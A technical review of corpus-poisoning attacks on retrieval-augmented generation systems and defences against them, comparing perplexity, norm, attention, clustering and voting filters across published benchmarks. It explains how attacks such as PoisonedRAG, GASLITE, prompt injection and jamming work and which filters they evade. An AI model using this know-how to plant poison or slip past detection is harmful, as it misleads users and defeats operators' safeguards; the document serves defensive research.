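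The table shows the average perplexity of the planted documents under Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model released in 2024. It also gives the results for HotFlip, the token-swapping method behind the 2023 attack, and for a baseline that replaces 30% of a document's tokens at random. All three methods started from the same documents. The last two datasets contain financial questions and debates.

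| Dataset | Average length of genuine documents | Continuous-space attack | 30% random tokens | HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, 2019 queries | 56 words | 189 | 1,638 | 6,033 |
| MS MARCO, 2020 queries | 56 words | 166 | 1,793 | 6,391 |
| Natural Questions | 79 words | 231 | 2,889 | 8,022 |
| Quora | 11 words | 462 | 10,266 | 59,469 |
| FiQA | 132 words | 159 | 1,664 | 6,072 |
| Touché-2020 | 292 words | 522 | 7,366 | 14,038 |

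The perplexity of HotFlip's documents was 27 to 129 times that of documents from the continuous-space attack. Both methods imitated one document at a time, so the difference must come from how they produced the text, not how many queries they targeted.

The random baseline shows a limit to how much averaging can hide. Its documents had an average perplexity above 1,600 on every dataset, even though 70% of each document was unchanged. Random replacements are scattered through the text, so they also make the unchanged words around them harder to predict. A strange passage confined to one place raises the perplexity of the remaining text much less.

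On Quora, the perplexity scores of the continuous-space attack's documents overlapped with those of the genuine top-ranked documents, so the two would be hard to separate with a perplexity filter. HotFlip's documents were easy to distinguish from genuine ones. But Quora is an unusually favourable case for the attacker, because its documents are questions averaging 11 words, and short texts tend to have high and variable perplexity even when they are genuine.

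The paper doesn't make the same comparison on the other datasets. A perplexity of 231 is low for nonsense, but a genuine 79-word Wikipedia passage would probably score much lower under the same model. The attack is harder to detect than HotFlip, but the Quora result doesn't show that its longer passages would stay below a well-chosen threshold.

Human reviewers could reject some passages that a perplexity filter lets through. Three specialists in information retrieval looked at 30 documents from the continuous-space attack and judged that 90% of them did not answer the query. However, reviewing passages by hand is practical only for a small number of them.

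### A few strange tokens in a long document

*Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that adds about ten tokens to an existing document so that the retriever stops returning it. This is the opposite of most corpus poisoning, which tries to get documents retrieved. The attacker doesn't know which queries people will ask or which retriever the system uses. On one retriever, the attack reduced the share of relevant documents in the top 25 from 35.8% to 28.5%, averaged over four datasets.

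The added tokens are plainly out of place. One biology article of about 7,000 characters, for example, ends with a jumble of programming terms and unrelated word fragments. The attack raised every document's perplexity, but rarely by enough to make the document stand out from the rest of the collection.

| Dataset | Attacked documents above the 100th-highest clean score | Attacked documents above the highest clean score |
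|---|---|---|
| Economics | 7.3% | 0% |
| Psychology | 3.5% | 0% |
| Biology | 11.4% | 0% |
| Robotics | 2.7% | 0% |

The collections hold between 50,000 and 62,000 documents each, so a threshold at the 100th-highest score flags only about 0.2% of the clean ones. At that threshold, the filter missed at least 88% of the attacked documents in every collection. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but the test doesn't show how many more, or how many clean documents it would also flag.

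Averaging explains the biology example well. An article of 7,000 characters has roughly 1,750 tokens. If these have an average log-probability of −3 and the ten added tokens average −12, perplexity rises only from 20 to 21. But most documents in these collections are far shorter, averaging around 80 to 120 tokens. Adding the same ten tokens to a 100-token document would raise its perplexity to about 46, which is more than double the original score but still well within the range of a collection that contains some very unpredictable text.

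A windowed score would suit this attack better. If the last 20 tokens of the biology article are ten ordinary tokens and the ten added ones, that window scores about 1,800. An operator who keeps old copies could also compare each document's perplexity with that of its earlier version, rather than with scores across the whole collection. This should help because the attack raised perplexity in every case.

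This attack is neither clearly targeted nor clearly untargeted, because it affects one document but any query that document would have answered. The attack shows that adding obvious gibberish doesn't raise a passage's average score much if the gibberish is short and the rest of the text is genuine.

### Targeted poison that the filter should catch

A perplexity filter can catch unreadable text even when the attack is narrow. In the continuous-space study, each HotFlip document imitated a single document, yet their perplexities were in the thousands or tens of thousands. The DirtyRAG paper reports an AUC of at least 0.9, while Kumar and Sahaym report 0.773 for PoisonedRAG, which also suggests that the filter's performance on targeted attacks varies with the attack and the set-up.

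GASLITE is another targeted attack whose standard passages should be easy to flag. The readable message in each passage lowers the average perplexity, but a short one, such as "Voldemort was right all along!", does little to hide the optimised string. If the message and the string were equally long, and the string's perplexity were as high as in the first table, the passage's perplexity would be 245.

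Ben-Tov and Sharif also adapted GASLITE to evade common defences, and the adapted variants succeeded. A filter that catches the standard attack may therefore not stop an attacker who expects the filter. But making a passage read more naturally restricts the tokens the optimiser can use, so an adapted passage may rank lower or work for fewer queries. A filter can still be worthwhile if it makes attacks less effective in this way.

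### Readable text aimed at every query

The comparisons so far vary the wording and hold scope roughly constant. Testing whether scope has an effect of its own would require readable passages that an ordinary retriever returns for almost any query. If a perplexity filter missed those too, that would confirm that wording alone determines the result. Existing attempts to write such passages each fall short in some way.

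When Zhong and colleagues warned that attackers might learn to write fluent passages, they cited a 2021 paper on text classification by Song and colleagues. It describes natural-looking phrases that mislead a classifier when added to almost any input, which shows that an attack can be both fluent and broadly effective in at least one setting. But misleading a classifier only requires pushing an input into the wrong category, whereas a planted passage has to outrank nearly everything else in a collection.

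The continuous-space attack comes closer. Its corpus-wide version groups the documents in a collection by similarity and imitates the most central document in each group, without using any queries. Its perplexity may be similarly moderate, because it generates text the same way as the version in the table, which imitates top-ranked documents. However, the paper reports perplexity only for the version in the table, and both versions produce nonsense.

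The success rate of the corpus-wide version is also hard to compare with those of other untargeted attacks. On Touché-2020, it was high when planted documents made up 0.01% of the collection, or about 38 documents. But under the paper's measure, an attack succeeds if a planted document outranks the lowest-ranked relevant one. Touché-2020 has 19 relevant documents per query on average, so a planted document can meet this test without ranking near the top.

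The attack by Long and colleagues comes closest in another respect, because its planted passages are almost normal prose and can be retrieved for questions on any subject. Even film reviews with errors added reached the top 25 results for 14% of queries with errors from WebQuestions, a question set that is not specifically about films.

GPT-2's perplexity scores would not have exposed these passages, even though they are retrieved for a wide range of questions. But the attack needs a backdoored retriever. A normal retriever would return a randomly chosen Wikipedia passage mainly for questions about that passage's subject.

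## How both filters perform across many attacks

Most tests of these filters cover one or two attacks, and each uses its own retriever, language model and threshold. RAG Security Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, runs 13 attacks and seven defences in the same system. Both filters appear almost useless in its main results, but the appendix gives two reasons for caution. The norm filter seems to have flagged no texts at all, and the perplexity filter caught some attacks on other question sets.

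### Results on Natural Questions

Seven of the attacks are meant to make the system give a particular wrong answer to a chosen question. Three are meant to make it refuse a chosen question, and three to make it refuse any question that contains a trigger. For each category, Zhang and colleagues picked 100 questions where the unpoisoned system did not already respond as the attacker wanted.

Many of the attacks are variants of a few designs. The prompt-injection attacks replace PoisonedRAG's false passage with an instruction to give the attacker's answer. AGGD is the token-swapping method of Su and colleagues, applied here to a single question. CorruptRAG-AS is the basic version of CorruptRAG, and CorruptRAG-AK is the more natural-sounding version. The three jamming attacks make the system refuse to answer. One uses an instruction, another uses a passage from a language model, and the third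 uses text optimised against the system's answers. AgentPoison, first developed against AI agents, optimises the trigger itself and adds an instruction to refuse.

The perplexity filter used Llama 2, a 2023 language model. According to the appendix, the last column gives the share of poisoned texts that each filter missed.

| Attack | Success, no filter | Success, perplexity filter | Success, norm filter | Reported miss rate, perplexity / norm |
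|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 60% | 61% | 100% / 100% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 64% | 63% | 64% | 100% / 100% |
| Prompt injection, black-box | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% / 94% |
| Prompt injection, white-box | 97% | 98% | 97% | 100% / 100% |
| AGGD | 51% | 50% | 50% | 0% / 91% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% | 90% | 90% | 0% / 90% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 89% | 89% | 0% / 100% |
| Jamming, instruction | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% / 85% |
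| Jamming, language model | 87% | 88% | 87% | 95% / 95% |
| Jamming, optimised | 59% | 63% | 63% | 81% / 81% |
| AgentPoison | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% / 100% |
| BadRAG | 35% | 35% | 36% | 51% / 51% |
| Phantom | 0% | 4% | 3% | 0% / 0% |

Differences of one or two percentage points between columns mean little, because the paper's three results for unfiltered black-box PoisonedRAG under the same settings are 61%, 62% and 63%.

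Some of the other defences did much better. InstructRAG, for example, asks the language model to explain how the retrieved texts support its answer, and to rely on its own knowledge if they don't help. It cut black-box prompt injection from 94% to 41%, and jamming with a passage written by a language model from 87% to 0%.

### What the miss rates mean

The appendix gives a false-positive rate of 0% for both filters against all 13 attacks, but the detection scores seem to cover only the five texts that the system retrieved for each question. Black-box PoisonedRAG supplied 96% of the 500 retrieved texts, which left only about 20 harmless ones to test the filters on, and AgentPoison supplied all of them. Phantom gives the best estimate because its texts never reached the top five, so all 500 retrieved texts were harmless. But even 500 texts are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 0.5%,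 which would mean about 13,400 wrongly flagged passages in the whole collection.

For all 13 attacks, the norm filter's accuracy equalled the share of retrieved texts that were harmless. It was 4% against black-box PoisonedRAG and 63% against BadRAG, whose poisoned texts made up 37% of the retrieved texts. This match would be expected if the filter flagged nothing, because it would then be right about every harmless text and wrong about every poisoned one.

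If so, the miss rates below 100% are misleading. The system probably retrieved no BadRAG texts for about half of the questions, and the calculation counted each of those questions as a miss rate of zero. The 51% for BadRAG would then not mean that the filter caught half of the poison. Phantom's texts were never retrieved, so its miss rate is zero only because the filter had nothing to catch.

Zhang and colleagues say only that they selected "an appropriate threshold", so the norm filter's threshold may have been too high. Or the system may have rescaled all embeddings to the same length for cosine similarity, which would leave a norm filter nothing to detect. Either way, these results are very weak evidence of how well a working norm filter would do.

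The perplexity filter's accuracy follows the same pattern except on AGGD and the two versions of CorruptRAG. Its reported miss rate of 0% on these three can't be right, because a filter with no misses and no false positives would be 100% accurate. This one was 46% accurate on AGGD, 22% on CorruptRAG-AS and 14% on CorruptRAG-AK. Based on those accuracies, it caught about 31% of the retrieved AGGD texts and under 10% of the CorruptRAG texts. The texts it missed were enough to keep the attacks' success rates unchanged.

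### Perplexity on the other question sets

The benchmark's main text gives filter results only for Natural Questions. The appendix adds four more standard question sets, where the perplexity filter did better. Each cell shows the attack's success rate without a filter, then with the perplexity filter.

| Attack | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | BoolQ | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 81% / 83% | 81% / 81% | 65% / 60% | 91% / 89% |
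| CorruptRAG-AK | 99% / 99% | 96% / 96% | 91% / 91% | 96% / 96% |
| Jamming, optimised | 69% / 51% | 35% / 18% | 51% / 47% | 80% / 66% |
| AgentPoison | 100% / 57% | 100% / 40% | 100% / 86% | 100% / 64% |

All four attacks are targeted, but the perplexity filter mainly affected the two that use optimised text and made little or no difference to the two that use ordinary prose. This is consistent with the filter responding to an attack's wording rather than its scope. The norm filter left AgentPoison at 99% or 100% on all four sets.

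The filter may have caught more of AgentPoison than the success rates suggest. On HotpotQA, it reportedly caught all the poisoned texts, with a false-positive rate of 7%, yet the system still refused to answer 57% of the questions. This is possibly because the filter removed all five retrieved texts, leaving the language model with nothing to answer from, so it replied "I don't know". The benchmark would count that refusal as a success for the attacker. Success rates for attacks that cause refusals can therefore understate how much poison a filter removes, although users still get no answer.

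It is unclear why the same filter had no effect against AgentPoison on Natural Questions, though a different threshold may explain it. The paper's conclusion that detection methods have "negligible impact across most attack types" is fair for readable poison but too broad for optimised text.

### Missing and weakened attacks

The benchmark includes no untargeted attack. Zhang and colleagues describe the jamming attacks as making a system refuse "general user queries", but in their formal definition the attacker plants texts for each chosen question. They cite the 2023 attack by Zhong and colleagues as a source for the norm filter, but did not include it among the 13 attacks they tested. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the filters would have done better against untargeted poison in the same system.

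BadRAG and Phantom were far weaker than in their original papers until Zhang and colleagues switched to the dot product. All the filter tests use cosine similarity, so the most informative test of the norm filter, against these attacks under the dot product, is missing.

PoisonedRAG was also weaker, although its texts filled nearly all the top places. Zhang and colleagues used the original code but had GPT-4o-mini write the false passages, and it often failed to produce a working one within the allowed number of tries. Switching to GPT-4.1 raised the black-box version's success rate from 62% to 84%. They kept GPT-4o-mini because one run on Natural Questions cost about $10, compared with $96 for GPT-4.1 and $390 for GPT-4. The choice of model could also affect the perplexity filter's results, as it seems to have done in the GraphRAG study.

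### One filter, different poison

Kumar and Sahaym show how much a perplexity filter's performance can vary even when each attack targets a single question. They used four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, each with 100 target questions, and evaluated the filters on 40 of these. For Natural Questions, they used the poisoned passages released with PoisonedRAG. For the medical, financial and legal collections, a program generated new poison from PoisonedRAG's published template, without using a language model.

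The GPT-2 perplexity threshold is the 99th percentile of perplexity among harmless texts retrieved for a separate set of questions. The table also shows what the filter would miss at a lower threshold that flags 5% of harmless texts.

| Poison | Harmless texts flagged | Poison missed | Poison missed at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.5% | 100% | 80.9% |
| Natural Questions, without the copied question | 0.5% | 100% | 86.6% |
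| Medical | 0% | 6.2% | 4.6% |
| Financial | 0.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Legal | 0% | 55.1% | 39.2% |

The AUC was 0.773 for the original Natural Questions passages, 0.729 without the copied question and 0.993 for the medical poison. Kumar and Sahaym attribute the contrast to the collections and to how the texts were generated, and both seem to matter. Text from a rigid template probably reads less naturally than a language model's prose, which would explain why the medical poison was easy to catch. But the filter missed all of the financial poison, which also came from a template. The financial collection draws on reports that mix text with tables, so many of its harmless documents may also have high perplexity.

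Scope can't explain any of this variation, because it was the same in every row. A defender would think the filter excellent after testing it only on the medical poison, but useless after testing it only on the financial poison.

Some other filters depend more on the copied question. RAGuard, a published filter, compares how predictable the two halves of a text are and checks the text's similarity to the query. When Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt it, their version missed 19.1% of the original Natural Questions poison but 76.3% after they deleted the copied question, with a false-positive rate of about 6% in both tests. A simple search for the exact question in each text caught all of the original poison, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. Good results on PoisonedRAG may therefore show only that a filter can detect the copied question.

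However, deleting the question from the poisoned texts makes them less likely to be retrieved. With Contriever, the top five results held an average of 4.79 poisoned texts per question when the texts included the question, and 2.40 when they didn't.

The study provides no new evidence on norm filters because its retriever gives every text an embedding of length 1. Kumar and Sahaym therefore describe the norm check in their tests as "inert".

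### Why a good ranking may not be enough

AUC reflects how a filter ranks all the texts, but whether a strict threshold works depends on the few harmless texts with the highest scores.

Suppose that of 100 harmless passages, 75 have a perplexity of 20, 20 have a perplexity of 60, and five have a perplexity of 300. Every poisoned passage has a perplexity of 40. A poisoned passage outscores a harmless one 75% of the time, so the AUC is 0.75. But any threshold low enough to catch the poisoned passages also flags the 25 harmless passages with higher perplexity, so a filter limited to a 5% false-positive rate would catch no poisoned passages.

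The results are similar for PoisonedRAG's passages on Natural Questions. Even the more lenient threshold misses most of them, so the problem is mainly the score rather than the threshold.

In other cases the score is good but the threshold is in the wrong place. Kumar and Sahaym trained a detector that caught all of the original medical poison but missed 98.6% of it after they altered it. The altered texts still mostly scored higher than harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.953, but too low to cross the old threshold. With a lower threshold that flagged 5% of harmless texts, the detector missed only 32.1% of the altered poison.

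With the looser threshold, the filter wrongly removes an average of one harmless text for every two questions if a system retrieves ten harmless texts per question.

Readers of published evaluations often can't tell which of these problems a filter has. Of the 21 evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, only one reports a ranking measure such as AUC, and over half omit the false-positive rate at the threshold in use. A low attack success rate isn't enough to show that a filter works well, since a filter that deleted every document would also achieve it. RAG Security Bench reports false positives, but its figures for most attacks are based on very few harmless texts.

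### The missing comparison

To test whether targeting itself helps poison evade these filters, a study would have to vary only the scope of the attack. It would use the same retriever, collection and writing method to produce passages aimed at a single question, at a topic and at any query, all with the same message and length. The researchers would set each filter's threshold once, on trusted text, so that the false-positive rate was the same for every scope, and then compare the miss rates.

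About 100 passages per scope would be enough to estimate each miss rate to within roughly ten percentage points. Setting the threshold would take thousands of harmless texts, because with only 200, a 1% false-positive rate depends on the two highest scores. The study should also count a miss only if the system retrieves the passage, because a poisoned passage does no harm otherwise.

If wording alone determines what a perplexity filter catches, its miss rate should be about the same for all three scopes. If it missed more of the single-question passages, narrow scope would itself help passages evade the filter, perhaps because an optimiser aiming at one question keeps more natural phrases. The norm filter should miss fewer passages as the scope widens, but only on a dot-product retriever whose embeddings vary in length. Researchers could test all three scopes with optimised text, but only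 single questions and perhaps narrow topics with ordinary prose, because nobody seems to have written prose that an unmodified retriever returns for any query.

Comparing results from separate studies is a poor way to isolate the effect of targeting. Su and colleagues reported that their untargeted AGGD passages were easy to filter, whereas the benchmark's perplexity filter caught only about 31% of the AGGD texts on Natural Questions. The benchmark's texts were targeted, but they also had a readable false passage attached to each optimised string, so either change could explain the difference.

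GASLITE (Ben-Tov and Sharif) seems to be the closest published study. It covers all three scopes with one optimiser and the same number of optimised tokens, but it tests the filters only on passages aimed at topics, and each filter on a different retriever. The perplexity filter, run on E5, detected GASLITE's standard passages with no false positives.

Their code is public, so other researchers could build passages for all three scopes and run both filters on them. They would mainly need to change the messages, because the difference between them could affect perplexity on its own. The topic passages open with negative statements that GPT-4 wrote about the topic, while the others open with toxic statements from an existing dataset.

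## Other traces that targeted poison leaves

Perplexity and norm filters check each passage on its own. A planted passage has to change an answer, usually in competition with genuine passages, so a defender can also check how it relates to the answer and to the other texts in the collection. Several such checks catch fluent targeted poison that a perplexity filter misses, but most work poorly when the attacker plants the only passage on a subject.

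### Influence on the answer

In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) argue that an attack can't be both successful and stealthy if the attacker controls only a few of the retrieved passages. If one passage in ten determines the answer, it must have influenced the language model more than the other nine did, however natural its wording.

They define stealth through a game:

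1. A referee picks a question and retrieves the top k passages from the clean collection.
2. The attacker, who knows the whole system, plants a limited number of texts, and the referee retrieves again.
3. The referee gives the defender both sets of passages in random order, and the defender guesses which one contains poison.

A defender who guesses at random wins half the time, so the defender's advantage is the difference between their chance of winning and one half. An attack is perfectly stealthy if no defender with realistic computing power has any advantage.

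Choudhary and colleagues built a defender that uses attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that roughly indicate how much each input token contributes to each output token. The defender adds up the attention that the answer gives to each passage and converts the totals to percentages. Harmless passages tend to get similar shares, while a successful planted passage gets a much larger one, so the defender picks the set whose shares vary more as the poisoned one. On average, it was right for 78% of successful attacks, an advantage of 0.28.

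A real operator has only one set of passages, so the practical version of the method compares the variance with a threshold of 26.2. If nine of ten passages get equal shares of attention and the tenth gets x%, the variance is (x − 10)² / 9, which passes the threshold once x is above about 25. When the variance is above the threshold, the filter removes the passage with the largest share, and repeats this until the variance is low enough or it has removed as many passages as the operator thinks an attacker could have planted.

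The threshold is one standard deviation above the average variance of clean sets. If the variances were normally distributed, about 16% of clean sets would exceed it and lose a passage. Choudhary and colleagues accept these false alarms because losing one harmless passage in ten rarely changes the answer. Without an attack, the filter lowered accuracy by 4% to 6% on average.

The table gives some of their results with one planted text among ten retrieved passages. RealtimeQA is a set of questions about current news. Each cell shows the share of correct answers, then the attack success rate, here the share of answers containing the attacker's claim.

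| Language model, questions and attack | No filter | Attention filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, RealtimeQA, prompt injection | 5.8% / 88.2% | 60.2% / 5.0% |
| GPT-4o, RealtimeQA, PoisonedRAG | 55.6% / 26.6% | 61.4% / 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version), Natural Questions, prompt injection | 33.3% / 33.0% | 38.6% / 19.3% |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG | 56.8% / 5.8% | 51.8% / 3.6% |

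The filter helped most where the attack was strong. In the last row, the attack rarely worked, and the filter removed more correct answers than false ones. GPT-4o's attention weights are not public, so the researchers used those of Mistral-7B, an open model, instead.

Under attack, the filter's accuracy was up to about 20 percentage points higher than RobustRAG's, an earlier defence. Attacks adapted to the filter succeeded on up to 35% of questions, but they took roughly a thousand times as much computation as ordinary attacks.

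The argument's weak point is that genuine passages can also have outsized influence. If only one genuine passage contains the right answer, the language model should rely on it heavily, and the filter may remove it. Choudhary and colleagues therefore assume that at least two genuine passages support the right answer and that planted texts are a minority. They also note that poison could leave a trace that is too hard to compute in practice.

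Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, measure the same concentration of attention using entropy, which is high when the shares are even and low when a few passages dominate. For shares w₁ to w₅, the entropy is

H = −(w₁ ln w₁ + w₂ ln w₂ + … + w₅ ln w₅)

Five equal shares give 1.61. If two planted passages take 40% each and three genuine ones split the rest, the entropy falls to 1.27.

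The D-SCAN detector feeds entropy and related measures into a simple trained classifier. Its tests replaced two of five retrieved passages with PoisonedRAG texts, using three question sets that require combining facts from several documents. The AUC ranged from 0.83 to 0.93 when the language model answered each question ten times, and from 0.80 to 0.88 when it answered once. D-SCAN also detected attacks that failed to change the answer, though it detected successful ones better.

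Ren and colleagues also found that the language model was more confident in its answers when the passages included poison. Poisoned answers tend to have lower perplexity than clean ones, so measuring the perplexity of the answer instead of the passages would not help.

D-SCAN's results may not hold for simple factual questions. Answering a question that combines several facts requires several passages, but one genuine passage may be enough for a simple question. The model's attention could then concentrate on that passage even without an attack.

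*Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) uses a cruder sign of influence. A small language model answers the question from each passage separately. The filter then counts the words in the passage that resemble words in the question or the answer, and divides by the number of different words in the passage. PoisonedRAG's texts score highly because they pack the question and the false answer into a few sentences. The score is designed around those texts, so Kumar and Sahaym's finding that some detectors rely on how the test poison was built is a particular concern here.

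### Similarity among planted texts

The five texts that PoisonedRAG inserts for each question resemble one another because they all give the same false answer. TrustRAG, a defence that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2025, clusters the retrieved passages by their embeddings and removes clusters that look like poison. The language model then compares the remaining passages with one another and with information from its training. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, TrustRAG cut the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions from 62% to 5%, while the perplexity filter barely changed it.

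*GuardRAG* (2026) provides more direct evidence of this similarity, from 900 cases covering three attacks and three datasets. In 896 of them, the planted texts were closer to one another than to the genuine passages. In 862, a clustering algorithm put all the planted texts in one group, though that group may also have included some genuine passages.

*BiRD* (2026) attributes the clustering to attackers pulling every planted text towards the same query. Geometry gives this some support, since two passages that each have a cosine similarity of c with the query must have a similarity of at least 2c² − 1 with each other. When c is 0.9, that minimum is 0.62, so the passages must be fairly similar. When c is 0.7, the minimum is about zero, so two genuine passages can both be relevant and have little in common.

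Closeness to the query is a less reliable sign of poisoning than closeness among the planted texts. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) warns that a classifier based only on embeddings may confuse poison with relevant clean passages, since both lie near the query.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that looks for repetition in the words instead. TRACE finds the words in each passage that most affect how likely the language model is to begin its response with "Yes, the answer is:". It keeps words or phrases that are influential in several passages, then repeats the analysis with each of these in place of the opening phrase. If influential words still recur, TRACE raises an alert.

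An operator can choose how many passages must share a word. When three of the five had to share it in the first stage and two in the second, TRACE detected over 90% of PoisonedRAG attacks on nearly all the language models tested. It also identified the attacker's false answer for about 90% of questions from Natural Questions and MS MARCO, which could help staff investigate an alert. With a stricter setting, TRACE detected about 88% of attacks and had a false-positive rate of 13%.

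Honest sources also repeat the right answer. Chen and colleagues collected 17 sets of clean passages, each with at least three that supported the correct answer, and TRACE raised a false alarm in 39% of its tests on them. In most of these false alarms, the recurring word TRACE reported was part of the correct answer, so it can detect agreement but can't distinguish honest agreement from poisoning.

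None of these comparisons works on a single planted text such as CorruptRAG's, because there are no other planted texts for it to resemble. TRACE needs a word to recur in several passages, so it would detect a lone planted text only if genuine passages happened to share its influential words. TrustRAG's second stage could still catch the text, but only if the language model already knows enough about the subject to doubt the claim. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes TrustRAG as effective against single planted texts, but *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) lists that case as untested.

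An outlier filter, which flags a single passage that lies far from the rest, would tend to miss the most effective poison. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) found that planted texts close to the genuine passages misled the language model more often than distant ones did.

### Unusual directions in the embedding space

A passage can have an ordinary norm and lie close to genuine passages, yet differ from them in a direction in which genuine passages hardly vary. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to detect poison, with a check that can work on one planted text at a time.

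Their own attack copies a chosen question and adds other content, such as false treatment advice or someone's personal details. They call it "universal" because the added content can be almost anything, but it is targeted in this report's sense because it aims at chosen questions. Success rates were high across all 225 combinations of medical questions, collections, retrievers and added content they tested. In most cases, about 80% of the planted texts still reached the top two results after GPT-4 had rephrased the questions.

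The attack works because adding unrelated content to a question tends to shift its embedding at right angles to the original. If q is the question's embedding and v is a shift perpendicular to it, the new dot product with the question is

(q + v) · q = q · q + v · q = q · q

The added content therefore barely reduces the planted text's similarity to the question. Genuine medical passages are often not very similar to the questions they answer, so the planted text outranks them.

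To detect such texts, the defender needs a set of clean documents related to the questions that need protection. The detector measures how far a new passage lies from the average of these documents, giving more weight to directions in which they vary little. If the directions vary independently, the distance of a passage x is

d = √( ((x₁ − m₁)/s₁)² + ((x₂ − m₂)/s₂)² + … )

where m₁ is the clean documents' average in the first direction and s₁ is their standard deviation.

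Suppose the clean documents' embeddings average (5, 0), with standard deviations of 2 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. A genuine passage at (7, 0) has a norm of 7 and a weighted distance of 1 from that average. A planted passage at (5, 1) has a norm of about 5.1 and a weighted distance of 10. A filter that flags large norms would rank the genuine passage as more suspicious, while one that uses weighted distance would flag the planted passage.

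Xian and colleagues report near-perfect detection of their own attack and of PoisonedRAG in cases where norms and ordinary distances did not separate poisoned from clean documents. A closely related score, the directional relative shift, also measures movement in directions where clean texts vary little.

The check needs a sample of clean documents, which limits where it can be used. Many retrievers produce embeddings with 768 entries, and a sample of 768 or fewer documents always leaves at least one direction with no measured variation. The defender must then collect more documents or simplify the calculation. A genuine document on a new subject might also differ from the sample in an unusual direction. Because both attacks tested start from the target question, the results don't show how well the check would detect a false article written without that question.

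### Conflict with correct sources

Correct texts on the same question can weaken an attack even without a detector. Zhang and colleagues expanded their benchmark's collections with texts that support the correct answers. On Natural Questions, black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11%, and then to 3% with a larger expansion.

A large collection doesn't guarantee this protection. PoisonedRAG succeeded against one with 21 million Wikipedia passages, presumably because few of them addressed the question closely enough to displace the planted texts. Operators may do better to add several reliable documents on subjects an attacker is likely to choose. This might help less against CorruptRAG, whose texts describe the correct answer as outdated.

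RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, systematically uses such conflicts. The language model responds to each retrieved passage separately, so a planted text can affect only the response to that passage. The system then combines the responses.

A simple vote illustrates how this can provide a guarantee. Suppose the correct answer gets c votes and its nearest rival gets r. Replacing t genuine passages with planted ones can remove at most t votes from the correct answer and add t to the rival, so the correct answer still wins if

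c − r > 2t

If the vote is seven to one, the system can withstand two planted texts but not necessarily three. RobustRAG's actual methods combine keywords or next-token predictions, but they also depend on the attacker controlling only a limited number of passages.

Isolating passages means that the language model has to run several times per question and can't combine facts from different passages. In Choudhary and colleagues' tests, RobustRAG's keyword version often let fewer attacks through than the attention filter, but it also lost more correct answers. Its average accuracy on multiple-choice news questions without an attack was 56.0%, compared with 59.3% for the attention filter and 61.4% for no defence.

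PRA-RAG avoids most of the extra language-model runs by working with embeddings. It retrieves K passages, forms every subset of n passages, and joins the embeddings in each subset into one long vector. It then finds the subset whose vector lies closest to a majority of the others. It averages the embeddings in that subset, giving more weight to those similar to the query, and uses the result to produce the answer.

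The method works only if more than half of the subsets contain no planted text. With K = 10 and n = 2, there are 45 subsets. Two planted texts leave 28 clean subsets, which is enough, but three leave only 21. With five passages, the method tolerates only one planted text, whereas PoisonedRAG plants five.

PRA-RAG limited the attack success rate to 1%, with an accuracy of 71%, when 20% of the passages retrieved from MS MARCO were poisoned. Its mathematical guarantee limits how far poison can move the combined embedding, but does not ensure that the final answer is correct. The limit is three times a radius that the method calculates. PRA-RAG measures distances as angles of at most 180 degrees, so the guarantee is informative only when that radius is below 60 degrees. Tan and colleagues also assume that clean and poisoned texts are geometrically separable when they argue that the chosen subset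 is clean.

### Several layers with the same weakness

TriShieldRAG has three layers of checks. The first screens each document for suspicious wording. The second gives each remaining passage a trust score based on its source, the words it shares with the other passages and its relevance to the question. In the third, three language models from different companies vote on the answer.

On Natural Questions, the system cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 79% to 1%, and nearly all of the improvement came from the first layer. Poisoned texts adapted to evade that layer succeeded for 62% of questions with all three layers in place and 56% with no defence.

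Mohanty and colleagues then measured how the other two layers performed when the first caught nothing. They included a fixed number of planted texts among the five retrieved passages for each of 100 questions. Agreement is the average share of the three models that supported the most popular answer.

| Planted texts | Attack success rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
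| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when all five passages were poisoned and nearly every answer was wrong. Choosing them from different companies didn't make their errors independent, because the models all read the same passages. RobustRAG is better protected against this because its votes come from separate passages.

A defence that favours passages that agree with one another can also favour the poison. Mohanty and colleagues expected planted texts to look more consistent than genuine ones only once the planted texts made up half of the retrieved passages. The threshold was about 21% on Natural Questions and 25% on HotpotQA, so two planted texts among five were enough. On MS MARCO, whose genuine passages share more vocabulary, it was about 56%.

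When the models disagreed, the voting layer had the system discard the least trusted passages and try again. With no poison present, the system discarded a genuine passage for 11 of the 100 questions because the models had phrased the same fact differently.

### When provenance is the only evidence

Provenance means where a document came from, including who added it, when, and whether anyone reviewed it. It is the largest component of TriShieldRAG's trust score:

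trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

A curated source gets a provenance value of 1, an unknown source 0.5 and a known poisoned source 0.1. The system drops passages with a trust score below 0.35.

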